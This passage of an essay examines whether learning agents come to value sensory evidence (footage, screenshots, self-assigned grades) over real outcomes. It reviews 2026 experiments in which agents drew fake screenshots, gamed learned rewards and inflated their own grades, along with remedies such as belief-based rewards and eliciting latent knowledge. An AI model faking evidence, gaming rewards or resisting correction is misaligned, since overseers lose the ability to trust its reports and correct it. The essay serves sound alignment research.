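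Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that led to high reward. He accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent behind Ring and Orseau's results, would wirehead, because it maximises reward by definition. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a counterclaim by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

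Part of this dispute is about words. A training algorithm can search for policies that earn more reward without any of those policies having reward as its aim. In slides from 2026 on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on reward that can diverge in this way. It has to supply the signals for updating an agent, and it has to be something the agent tries to achieve.

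Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking unprompted, and he counts most of the cheating seen in current models as finding unintended solutions, which an agent can do without caring about reward.

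But substitution doesn't require an agent that wants reward. Turner expects an agent to settle on some past correlate of reward before it settles on reward itself. In a house without screens, the cleared table and the footage are both such correlates. His argument is therefore a reason to think the robot is less likely to pursue reward itself, but it gives little indication of whether the robot will value the cleared table or the footage.

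### The moon and the paper disc

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes discusses agents that do plan. He imagines someone whose hero says that the moon is wonderful. The listener becomes devoted to the moon, gazes at it, volunteers for lunar missions and would fight a villain who planned to blow it up. In Byrnes's model of the brain, one part produces thoughts and another assigns a value to each. The hero's remark has raised the value of every thought that involves the moon. Designers might do the same to an AI by finding the activity in its network that represents "human flourishing" and giving it a very high value.

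Byrnes says that the devotee wouldn't tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and alter his own mind to believe it was the moon, even though this would save him trouble. He would have to plan the change, and he judges his plans, like his other thoughts, by his current values, under which the moon isn't a piece of paper. Everitt and colleagues' remedy for reward tampering rests on the same reasoning. Tomasik (2014) applied it to AIs earlier, in an essay on wireheading, though he calls his argument speculative.

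Judging plans this way rules out self-deception, but an agent can also like a picture while knowing that it is one. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so the devotee also becomes keen on moon posters and moon trading cards. By the same rule, an AI that valued people clearing tables would place some value on films of it. Suppose it valued a clip at a fraction $w$ of a real clearing and added up the values. In the 100-step job, 80 clips would outweigh the 6 real clearings it could expect whenever $w$ exceeded 0.075. Byrnes doesn't say that agents add up value like this, but the argument about the paper disc doesn't rule it out.

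Byrnes himself acknowledges a further difficulty. If the designers locate "human flourishing" by having the AI watch YouTube and noting which parts of its network respond when somebody says the phrase, they may instead find "person saying the words", or even "person saying the words in a YouTube video". He suggests studying when those parts are active and what they connect to before giving their activity a high value. He also thinks it particularly important that the AI comes to treat the real world as real and videos as not. That may take some training in a robot body, which could put its developers at a disadvantage against competitors who skip it. He has no strong reason to think the plan wouldn't lead to a good future, but he doesn't claim to know that it would.

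One commenter replied that you can't value what you can't perceive. If you know the moon only as the white circle you see when you look up, you will protect a white circle, even if it is made of paper. The commenter added that judging plans by present values can make the mistake permanent. If the owner of a paper moon is told that the real one is a distant rock, he will judge that correction by values that count the paper as a moon. Because the rock is much harder to protect, accepting the correction will seem worse to him than rejecting it.

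Byrnes answered that people can care about things they will never perceive, such as creatures too far away for their light ever to reach us. The commenter then restated the objection in terms of concepts, arguing that you need some way of representing the moon to care about it, and that somebody who can't tell a real smile from a pained one can, in practice, care only about the shape of the mouth. Byrnes agreed that an AI built to his plan could end up valuing the wrong thing. The restated objection is partly right, because an agent can value an object it can't perceive only if its world model contains that object. A robot that predicts only camera frames has no concept of a table, so it can't value one.

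### The button, the wire and the video

In 2025, readers of Byrnes's post on the era of experience discussed how an agent that is rewarded when somebody presses a button could come to care about the right level of reality. One commenter thought the outcome would depend delicately on how clever the agent was. A very simple agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed, since they look the same as the real thing. A cleverer agent would care about the button. An agent slightly cleverer than that would notice the wire from the button to its own reward circuit and start to care about the wire.

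Byrnes replied that an agent which keeps learning would watch the video, receive no reward and lose interest, much as a depressed jazz lover puts on a record, feels nothing and doesn't bother again. He agreed that an agent which once tried short-circuiting the wire would want to do it again, as people do with addictive drugs. But before the first try, the agent judges the idea by the values that training has attached to the button, and by those values cutting into the wall would ruin the thing it values most. Knowing how the short circuit works wouldn't make the agent want it, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person addicted.

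The commenter suspected that people resist such temptations because evolution settled which parts of reality they would care about, and proposed that designers likewise do some of the learning outside the agent. Byrnes said that neither he nor anyone else had a plan for a reward that would make a superintelligent agent safe. He guessed that a solution exists, because some very capable people have good values.

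Byrnes's answer about the video works because his agent's reward depends on the physical press of the button, so continued learning would remove its interest in videos. The table-clearing robot's reward depends on the footage. Watching a convincing clip does give it a reward, so continued learning would teach it that the clip is the real thing and give it an interest in videos.

### What the robot would do with a tablet

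Suppose the designers train the robot in a house without screens, and somebody then leaves a tablet on the counter that has a clip of a table being cleared. What we should expect the robot to do depends on how it works.

If the robot plans by scoring predicted footage, as Chen and colleagues' system does, it will use the tablet as soon as it considers a plan to do so. Turner's argument doesn't apply, because the designers built the planner to maximise the score. Judging plans by the robot's current values doesn't help either, because the robot values only the score for footage.

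Cohen and Hutter's reasoning implies that a clone will ignore the tablet, or move it out of the way as a person would. It would behave differently only if it had learned a goal such as copying whatever people are doing now, and cloning gives it no incentive to act on such a goal.

People disagree most about a policy that learned from the score by reinforcement learning and now runs without it. Turner thinks the robot has learned habits involving plates and sinks, and will keep clearing the table even if it understands what the tablet could do. Those who think that reward does become the target expect the robot to switch to the tablet once it is capable enough to see the advantage. If the score is still training the robot, a single accident could be enough to make it pursue the video. Someone leaves a television on, the score jumps, and training strengthens whatever the robot was doing in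 front of the screen. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do to its values, but a household robot will come across screens long before then.

On Byrnes's argument, whether a robot with a rich world model wants the video depends on which of its concepts it has come to value. A robot that values people clearing real tables will leave the tablet alone, or take it down when it blocks the view. One that values footage will prop the tablet up and resist having its mistake corrected. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which concept training would produce, but his critic gives a reason to expect footage for any robot that has only ever known tables through a camera.

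## Has anything like this been observed?

Something similar to the tablet trick happened in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of short video clips. Africa and Ting cite one of the results, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. The gripper's reward was learned from people, and it staged the observation with its own body rather than a screen. But this is a single anecdote, and it doesn't show whether a gripper that could already grasp the object reliably would still have faked it.

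Later experiments have mostly studied faked evidence and training on a learned reward separately. Some let agents fake the evidence given to a grader, but never train them on that grader's scores. Others train agents on a learned reward but give them no way to fake the images it is computed from.

### Software agents that draw their own screenshots

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 114 office and technical jobs on a real Linux desktop. The agents could click and type like a person or use commands and code. They often had to submit screenshots as evidence that they had used a particular program, and a language model graded their submissions.

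Before every run, the agents received instructions to capture screenshots from the real desktop. The instructions listed the drawing libraries that agents must not use to fake screenshots, and included a warning that the grader would detect fakes. An agent that could not capture a screenshot could leave a note explaining why and lose only the points for that item.

Agents often faked screenshots anyway. Li and colleagues analysed 2,209 attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, of which 1,735 fell below the pass mark. They attributed 17.6 per cent of these failures to synthesised images, or about 305 attempts, one in seven of the total. In one, Opus 4.7 had to open an astronomical image in a viewer called DS9 and capture it at three brightness scalings. DS9 wouldn't start, so the agent drew three pictures with a plotting library and saved them under the screenshots' file names. In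 another job, GPT-5.5 took a real screenshot of a circuit board in 3D, then submitted a copy of it as the view from a different angle.

Such tricks work well on a grader that receives only the finished files. That kind of grader passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5 per cent of the jobs, compared with 33.3 per cent when the grader could also inspect a record of the agent's actions. Some of the difference came from other shortcuts, such as typing in a measurement that the agent never made.

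Only 30 per cent of the agents' attempts that Li and colleagues classed as cheating followed a real obstacle, such as a missing program. Obstacles didn't always lead to cheating, either. When a panel in a 3D viewer still hadn't opened after 14 tries, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it would add no fake interface elements. It then stopped without handing in anything, not even the note.

Li and colleagues describe the note as an alternative with no penalty and conclude that unclear instructions can't explain the fakes. They are right about the instructions, but an agent that used the note did lose points, so one that expected to get away with a fake had something to gain. They also report that across 13 models, cheating accounts for a growing share of failures as the pass rate rises. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a better model makes fewer honest mistakes, so cheating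 can make up more of its failures even if it cheats no more often. In their main comparison, Opus 4.7 passed more jobs than GPT-5.5, yet cheating made up a smaller share of its failures, about 30 per cent against 46 per cent.

*WeaveBench* is the clearest evidence here of an agent staging an observation. It doesn't show that a learned reward caused the staging, since nobody trained the agents on this grader, and the grader followed a written rubric. The agents acquired the habit in earlier training.

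Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. *CheatBench* (2026) compares nine agents on a broader range of cheating and finds rates from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat can reduce the rate substantially but doesn't reliably prevent cheating. In a chess task, the rate fell sharply when the prompt asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. The one-in-seven rate from *WeaveBench* comes from three models under one set of instructions, so it may not apply to other models or instructions.

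### Success that exists only in generated video

Some roboticists now train policies inside a video generator, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement. They call the generator a world model, though it may model only the frames. The policy gets its reward for generated footage, and the robot handles no real objects during this training. If the generator shows the gripper holding a cup that it would have missed in reality, the policy gets a reward for a success that wouldn't happen.

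*WoVR* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning inside a video generator can reward policies for exploiting the generator's systematic errors instead of making progress on the task. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports this in several of its baseline training runs, where the policies partly collapsed into movements that earned high reward inside the model but were poor or nonsensical in reality.

These policies did collect reward for footage of things that would not happen. But they didn't choose the footage over real outcomes, because they were trained inside a generator, where there were no real outcomes to choose. The experiment shows a policy exploiting a learned model, and the problem appears only when someone runs the policy on a real robot.

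The table-clearing robot could fail in the same way even in a house without screens, because it picks its movements by scoring predicted frames. It might choose a clumsy sweep of the arm because the predictor wrongly shows the plates vanishing. The real camera would then show the plates still on the table, and the resulting low score would correct the error, unless a tablet in front of the lens hid the plates.

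### The wrong drawer

In the most careful experiments on learned visual rewards, robots do physically act, but on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer received eight frames from each attempt and estimated the probability of success. Luo and colleagues measured the outcome separately, using the simulator's record of each drawer's position.

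The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and pulled the upper drawer instead in another 14.1 per cent. The table gives the change in each rate, in percentage points, after training on different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, the model of Lee and colleagues | +5.9 | +11.6 |
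| The simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from no change. The task, training method and starting policy were the same throughout, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra failures. The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials for each kind of training, the wrong drawer came open in 8.3 per cent of attempts before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record.

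Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was going well. The reward model, Robometer, also looked accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, that fell to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot achieves almost nothing, which makes them easy to spot.

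Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training under a KL penalty, the penalty on departures from the starting policy. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(\tau)$ the score for an attempt $\tau$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each attempt the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Under light training, a kind of outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. To illustrate, if every attempt got the average score for its kind and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while attempts that achieved nothing would become less common. Wrong-drawer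 failures can therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes.

Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. Before training, they used it to predict correctly which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. In that arrangement, the rate at which the robot stacked the decoy rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two it fell to zero.

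The upper drawer really did open, so the experiment shows a policy exploiting a learned reward without faking any observation. The formula also suggests why the tablet trick has not appeared this way. It multiplies each outcome's starting probability by a factor, so an outcome that the starting policy never produces stays at zero, however large the factor. Luo and colleagues' robot sometimes pulled the wrong drawer before training began, but it had no clip to play. If a table-clearing robot propped up a tablet even once in a thousand attempts, and the clip scored above average, the formula predicts that training would make this more frequent. Real training can also create behaviour that the starting policy lacked, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so a starting rate of zero does not guarantee safety.

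### Rewards that rise while the task fails

The robot in the drawer experiment got better at its task, but Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* where the robot didn't. They used a general-purpose vision-language model to judge from video whether a simulated robot arm had completed an assembly task with a nut, and trained a policy on those judgments alone. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to exploit these false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues use the case to motivate a remedy that rewrites the instruction given to the model.

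Training a model on robot data doesn't eliminate such mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for this kind of judgement, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. These scoring errors alone don't show a policy exploiting them, but a robot that got full marks for holding the monkey in the air would have no reason to put it down.

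The pattern appeared before robots had language models. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without giving them the game's score. The agents started from an expert's demonstrations. A judge then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the judge would prefer. In most runs the judge was a program that used the true score, which let Ibarz and colleagues compare the learned reward with the real one. They also covered the score on the screen so that the reward couldn't be inferred from it.

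Ibarz and colleagues tested their finished reward models by freezing them and training new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed. The paper illustrates this with one run per game, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But in all three games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. Lasting exploitation appeared only when the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons. As in the drawer experiment, the pictures were accurate but the function that scored them was faulty.

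*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Konrad Zolna and colleagues, describes a related weakness in imitation rewards, which is that discriminators can rely on visual features irrelevant to the task. In the kitchen, a discriminator might learn that the demonstrators' footage shows a blue tablecloth and the robot's doesn't. The robot would then get more reward for changing the cloth than for clearing the table. An agent could exploit this flaw in the learned reward, and changing the cloth would be a small step towards staging the picture.

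### Models that grade their own work

A language model that sets its own reward needs no picture at all. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" meant how closely the wording matched a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds, with a reward after every round, under one of three conditions:

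| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | Average grade about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05 |

The Control and Selfgrade figures are for Llama. The models inflated their own grades less on tasks with a clear right answer. In the Selfgrade condition, average grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 on film reviews, compared with about 0.92 on summaries. In the Honest condition, the gap on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

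Honest and Selfgrade use identical prompts and differ only in the source of the reward, so comparing them shows the effect of controlling the reward. On summaries, the gap was 0.55 in Honest and 0.92 in Selfgrade, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the Selfgrade gap. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but some of it may come from the metric. A decent summary can share few words with the reference, so a model that grades it generously isn't necessarily wrong.

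Africa and Ting also prove a lemma about when controlling a measurement beats doing the task. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent has an action $a_w$ that is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Repeating $a_w$ for ever is worth $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, which is the most that any policy can earn. Taking one honest action first, and doing as well as possible afterwards, is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. The difference is at least

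$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

An agent that maximises this reward therefore always prefers $a_w$, however heavily it discounts the future.

A self-grading model fits these assumptions well because a top grade takes no more effort to write than an honest one. The tablet fits them less well because setting it up takes the robot 20 steps. In the earlier example, clips are worth 0.98 per step and honest work is worth 0.054, so in an endless job the tablet is the better choice only if $0.98\,\gamma^{20}>0.054$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.87. With a lower discount factor, the robot would keep clearing tables.

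The experiment clearly shows an agent taking control of a measurement, but it differs greatly from the kitchen example. The experimenters gave the models control of the grade and rewarded them based on it, so the models didn't have to discover a weak point in the world. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. They didn't design their experiment to detect that.

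### A choice between the event and the clip

None of these experiments tests whether an agent that learned its reward from recordings would do a real task it can already do or use a convincing clip of that task instead. *WeaveBench* offers a choice between a real screenshot and a drawn one, but its agents didn't learn their goal from examples. The Tomato Watering grid world lets an agent choose between watering the real tomatoes and using a bucket that distorts its view of them, but its designers wrote the reward by hand and provided the fake view.

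Yudkowsky's toy problem requires more than an agent that leaves the fake alone. The algorithm must be free to form its goal at any level of its causal model, including raw sense data, and still settle on the real object when it could fool its own senses. The policies in the drawer experiment cannot fake the camera's view. Opryshko and colleagues' learner avoided the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model of the real tomatoes. By supplying it, they chose the right level for the learner, and that choice is the hard part of Yudkowsky's problem.

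A test with the table-clearing robot could use the earlier scenario, in which the robot trains in a house without screens and a tablet is later left on the counter. The robot would need a world model that included both the table and the camera's view of it, so that it could form a goal about either. The job would also have to be long enough to make using the tablet worthwhile. The experimenters would check the table with something the robot couldn't reach, as Luo and colleagues did with the simulator's record.

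A robot that cleared the table under these conditions might still have a sensory goal. It might not have worked out what the tablet could do, so the experimenters would need to show that a second robot of the same kind, deliberately rewarded for footage, could work it out. The reward model might also give screens a low score, in which case a robot whose only goal was footage would clear the table too. To rule this out, the clip would have to score at least as well as the real event.

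## Can the reward be about the people and not the picture?

In the Tomato Watering grid world, Opryshko and colleagues' learner avoided the observation-distorting bucket only when it scored its plans with a model of the real tomatoes. The general version of this remedy is to reward an agent based on its beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings.

So far the table-clearing robot's reward has been a function of footage, $R(o_t)$. Suppose the designers give the robot a world model that keeps track of plates the camera can't currently see, and a utility function $u$ that scores states of the room. The reward becomes the average utility of the states the robot thinks possible, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is:

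$$R(o_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[u(S_t)\mid h_t]=\sum_s P(s\mid h_t)\,u(s)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of everything the robot has observed and done. A robot that has just carried the plates to the sink and one that has just propped up a tablet may receive identical frames, and $R$ must then give them identical scores. The new reward can score them differently, because only one history includes propping up the tablet.

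### What a known fake earns

Let $u$ be 1 at a step when somebody finishes clearing the table and 0 at every other step. In the 100-step job, ten honest attempts that succeed 6 times in 10 earn an expected 6. The robot earns almost nothing by using the tablet, because a clip it loaded itself looks the same whatever is happening at the table, so watching it doesn't change the robot's belief about the table. This is also why the robot learned nothing from a known fake under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone clears the table unseen, 80 steps behind the tablet earn an expected 0.8, the same as standing idle.

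A 1.5 per cent chance of fooling the reward model was enough to make the tablet worth trying under the old reward. For the tablet to work under the new reward, the robot would have to fool itself, even though it judges the plan before acting and knows exactly what it is about to do.

A robot that mistakes somebody else's television for the table still gets the reward. Staged events also earn as much reward as before. If the robot hires a neighbour to lay and clear the table every 10 steps, it correctly believes that somebody has cleared the table ten times, and gets a reward of 10. When the reward depends on beliefs, a robot gains nothing from footage it knows is false, but the designers still have to choose a $u$ that excludes the neighbour.

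### From observations to a learned model

Daniel Dewey proposed a partial solution, observation-utility maximisation, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As Abram Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, such an agent scores its plans with its current utility function, much as in Everitt and colleagues' remedy for reward tampering. But the function still takes observations as input, so a clip still satisfies it. Dewey also described agents that begin without knowing their utility function and learn it, provided somebody tells them what counts as evidence about it. If the evidence is footage, the designers must still specify what it is evidence of.

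Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, answered Dewey and the delusion-box results by computing utility from a learned model. His agent looks for the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs, and then scores the program's internal states $z$:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

This is the robot's new reward, except that it uses the states of a learned program instead of the states of the room. Hibbard got the idea from his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cared about that. Watching a film wouldn't confuse him, because it would change only his beliefs about a make-believe world.

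His first worked example has three hidden switches that the agent can't influence. The agent observes two of them and gets a reward of 1 at each step if it correctly names the position of the third. The switches follow fixed rules, except that one has a 1 per cent chance at each step of ending up in the wrong position. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own observations. With the box off, it can work out the third switch's position from what it saw one step earlier. With the box on, it has to extrapolate, and errors accumulate. After 100 steps, its guess would be right only about 66 per cent of the time, so it leaves the box off.

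Hibbard concludes more generally that such agents need accurate estimates to maximise their utility, and so must keep observing the world. But the agent in his example gets its utility for guessing correctly, unlike the table-clearing robot. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that it has just cleared the table, it expects a utility of 0.7 whether it looks or not, since looking would raise its belief to 1 seven times in ten and lower it to 0 otherwise. Looking helps only if the robot can act on what it finds. It has no reason to put up a tablet, but it may have little reason to take one down. Hibbard does point out that an agent in a fully predictable world would stop valuing observation once it had an accurate model, and that he offers examples instead of a proof about a broad class of agents.

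Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal as a remedy for input tampering and call it a belief-based reward. They add that the designers can choose to reward the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to check. If the robot were rewarded only when it was at least 95 per cent sure, it would get nothing at 70 per cent, and looking would raise its expected reward to 0.7.

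They also say that the remedy requires the agent's beliefs to represent the task, and a model that learns by predicting future observations represents only what helps it predict them. In their grid world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, but it can also remove them all. The positions of the real diamonds therefore affect what it may see later, so tracking them helps the model predict. If a robot's tablet never came down, tracking the plates behind it would not help the robot's model predict what it will see.

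The reward function must then interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first code would now reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresaw this might resist any retraining of its world model. Everitt and colleagues have the agent plan as though it would always use its current model, so the code gives it no reason to interfere. Someone still has to work out what the code means.

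### Finding the table in a model without labels

A learned world model is a large collection of numbers, none of them labelled "table". In Hibbard's proposal, the designers write specifications, which can include text, images and sounds, and he assumes that some algorithm will match them to structures in the model. With the switches this is easy, because the specification is "the variable that the agent doesn't observe" and there is only one. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. In the discussion under *Half-baked idea*, an informal online post about teaching an AI to care about its surroundings, one participant asked whether Hibbard had ignored the main problem. He had, for the purpose of building a kitchen robot, because the robot would need the matching algorithm that he only assumes.

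In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth explains why the matching is hard. People mostly value things they infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are *latent variables* in a person's model of the world. To promote them, an AI needs something in its own model that corresponds to them, and there may be nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who cares whether ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, an accurate model won't contain anything that corresponds to them.

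Some concepts are different. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. By this standard, "plates on the table" should be among the easier concepts to find. "Happy" is harder, because it depends on what is going on inside a person, and a real smile can look like a fixed grin.

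He also describes what can go wrong when people judge the world from pictures. An AI shows them images and video from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place out of sight. People give low marks to worlds where they notice mass graves, and they mostly notice graves in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking them to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't predict all of an action's consequences.

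In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski separates several difficulties that Wentworth's argument combines. One is inferring what people value from what they do. Another is the mismatch between their concepts and the AI's. In Demski's example, people think of depression as a single condition, while an AI models it as many symptoms that reinforce one another and has no variable for depression itself. The AI shouldn't fall back on convincing people that depression has been cured, nor should it have to use their cruder model.

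Demski suggests that the AI's estimates should, in people's own judgement, track the real thing. If the designers required only that its estimates agree with people's, the AI could meet the requirement by fooling people. People can sensibly trust a specialist's diagnosis over their own, and a household could similarly trust the robot's belief about the table over a glance at its camera feed. This gives the designers a goal but not a way to train the AI to meet it. Even a correct match would leave what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, in which an AI that is still uncertain about people's values has an incentive to change them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

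The obvious way to find "table cleared" in the robot's model is to run labelled recordings through the model and look for whatever is active in the successes and inactive in the failures. But in every recording where somebody cleared the table, the camera also showed a cleared table, so the search could find the variable for what the camera would show instead of the variable for the table. The reward would then be a function of the robot's beliefs, as the designers intended, but those beliefs would be about footage. A clip of a cleared table would get full reward even if the robot knew it was a clip, because the robot would correctly believe that its camera shows a cleared table.

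*Half-baked idea* proposes a way to break the tie. The post imagines an AI watching a room full of animals through a camera. If the AI is told to find things that move like the animals in the video, it might pick out pixels on the camera's screen. But the world contains many more animals than ever appear on camera, so the AI could prefer the model that contains the most objects with the right properties. This requires a limit on complexity, which nobody has specified. Without one, as the post acknowledges, the AI could add any number of such objects to its model. A commenter added that the AI might attribute the properties to atoms or individual cells.

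### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known version of this problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of locks and other machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage is the same in both cases. But to predict the footage of the theft, the predictor may have had to work out that the diamond would be gone.

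To extract that information, the designers train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The simplest strategy is to train it on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope it still answers correctly in cases where they would be fooled.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to predict what a person would say after watching the footage. On the training cases, it gives the same answers as a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge of the diamond. When the thief puts up the screen, it reports that the diamond is there, because a person would think so. More training cases of the same kind don't help, since both reporters already answer them correctly. If people sometimes mislabel a glass copy as a diamond, the reporter that predicts people fits the data better than the one that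 translates, just as a theory about whoever presses the button fitted Yudkowsky's scarf example.

For the table-clearing robot, the reporter is the part of the reward function that determines from the robot's beliefs whether the table is cleared. If the reporter has learned to predict what a person watching the camera feed would say, the robot can earn its reward with a tablet even though its world model correctly represents the dirty plates.

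### Looking for the usual reason

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a later approach, based on explaining why observations usually look the way they do. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Some imaginary scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A about once in a million steps, but this actually happens about a hundred times as often.

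The scientists train a model to predict the readings, and then look inside the model for an explanation of the excess. It turns out that five cells sometimes form a glider and nothing gets in its way. To test whether a new pair of signals came from a glider, they check whether those two things happened in the model this time. In detail, the method works as follows:

1. It considers explanations that account for nearly all of the correlation in the training data, for instance 99.9 per cent.
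2. It searches for one that does this without also accounting for the new case.
3. If there is one, it flags the new case as possibly not a glider.

For the robot, the correlation could be between the sight of a table emptying and the sound of plates in the sink. Both usually occur because somebody is clearing up. A tablet that plays picture and sound produces both for a different reason, so the method would flag it even if nobody had labelled a tablet as a fake. This is the method's main advantage over training a reporter, which depends on people recognising the fakes.

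But it flags anything unusual. A "glider gun" is a pattern that emits gliders one after another, and these are real gliders, but they arise differently from those in the training data. The problem is more awkward for the table-clearing robot, because people cleared all the tables in its recordings, so a table cleared by a robot is itself unusual. ARC hopes to avoid this by looking for the latest common cause of the two signals, which would include the glider's journey but not its origin, though it says it isn't sure this will work.

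The method could also flag every new case, because any new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a green tablecloth. An explanation restricted to tables without green cloths would still cover nearly all the training data but not the new case. ARC thought it might be possible to rule out such artificial restrictions, but had not shown how. If the whole approach succeeded, it should distinguish a plan that would put a real strawberry on a plate from one that would put a convincing fake there, the distinction Yudkowsky drew in his webcam example.

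### Tests on trained systems

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of the problem into a test. It contains four collections of text examples, each example with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. A language model had learned to predict the measurements. Among examples in which every measurement was positive, a detection method had to separate those where the outcome really occurred from those where something had tampered with the measurements. It could also use other examples with measurements, including a trusted set known to be free of tampering. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. The results show that information about the real outcome can sometimes be recovered, but they don't show that it could be recovered from a robot's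 beliefs about a kitchen, because the examples were text and the language models are now old.

The 2026 experiments described earlier are relevant to different parts of the proposal. In *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 passed far fewer jobs once the grader could inspect its actions as well as its files. That supports including actions in the history $h_t$, although the grader was a separate system with a reliable log, and the test didn't involve the agents' own beliefs. Opryshko and colleagues' tomato result supports scoring plans on the state of the world, but it doesn't show how to find that state in a learned model.

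### Checking that the concept is the right one

As precautions for his own plan, Byrnes suggested studying the network and training the AI with a robot body. Both could also be used to check a concept found in the robot's world model.

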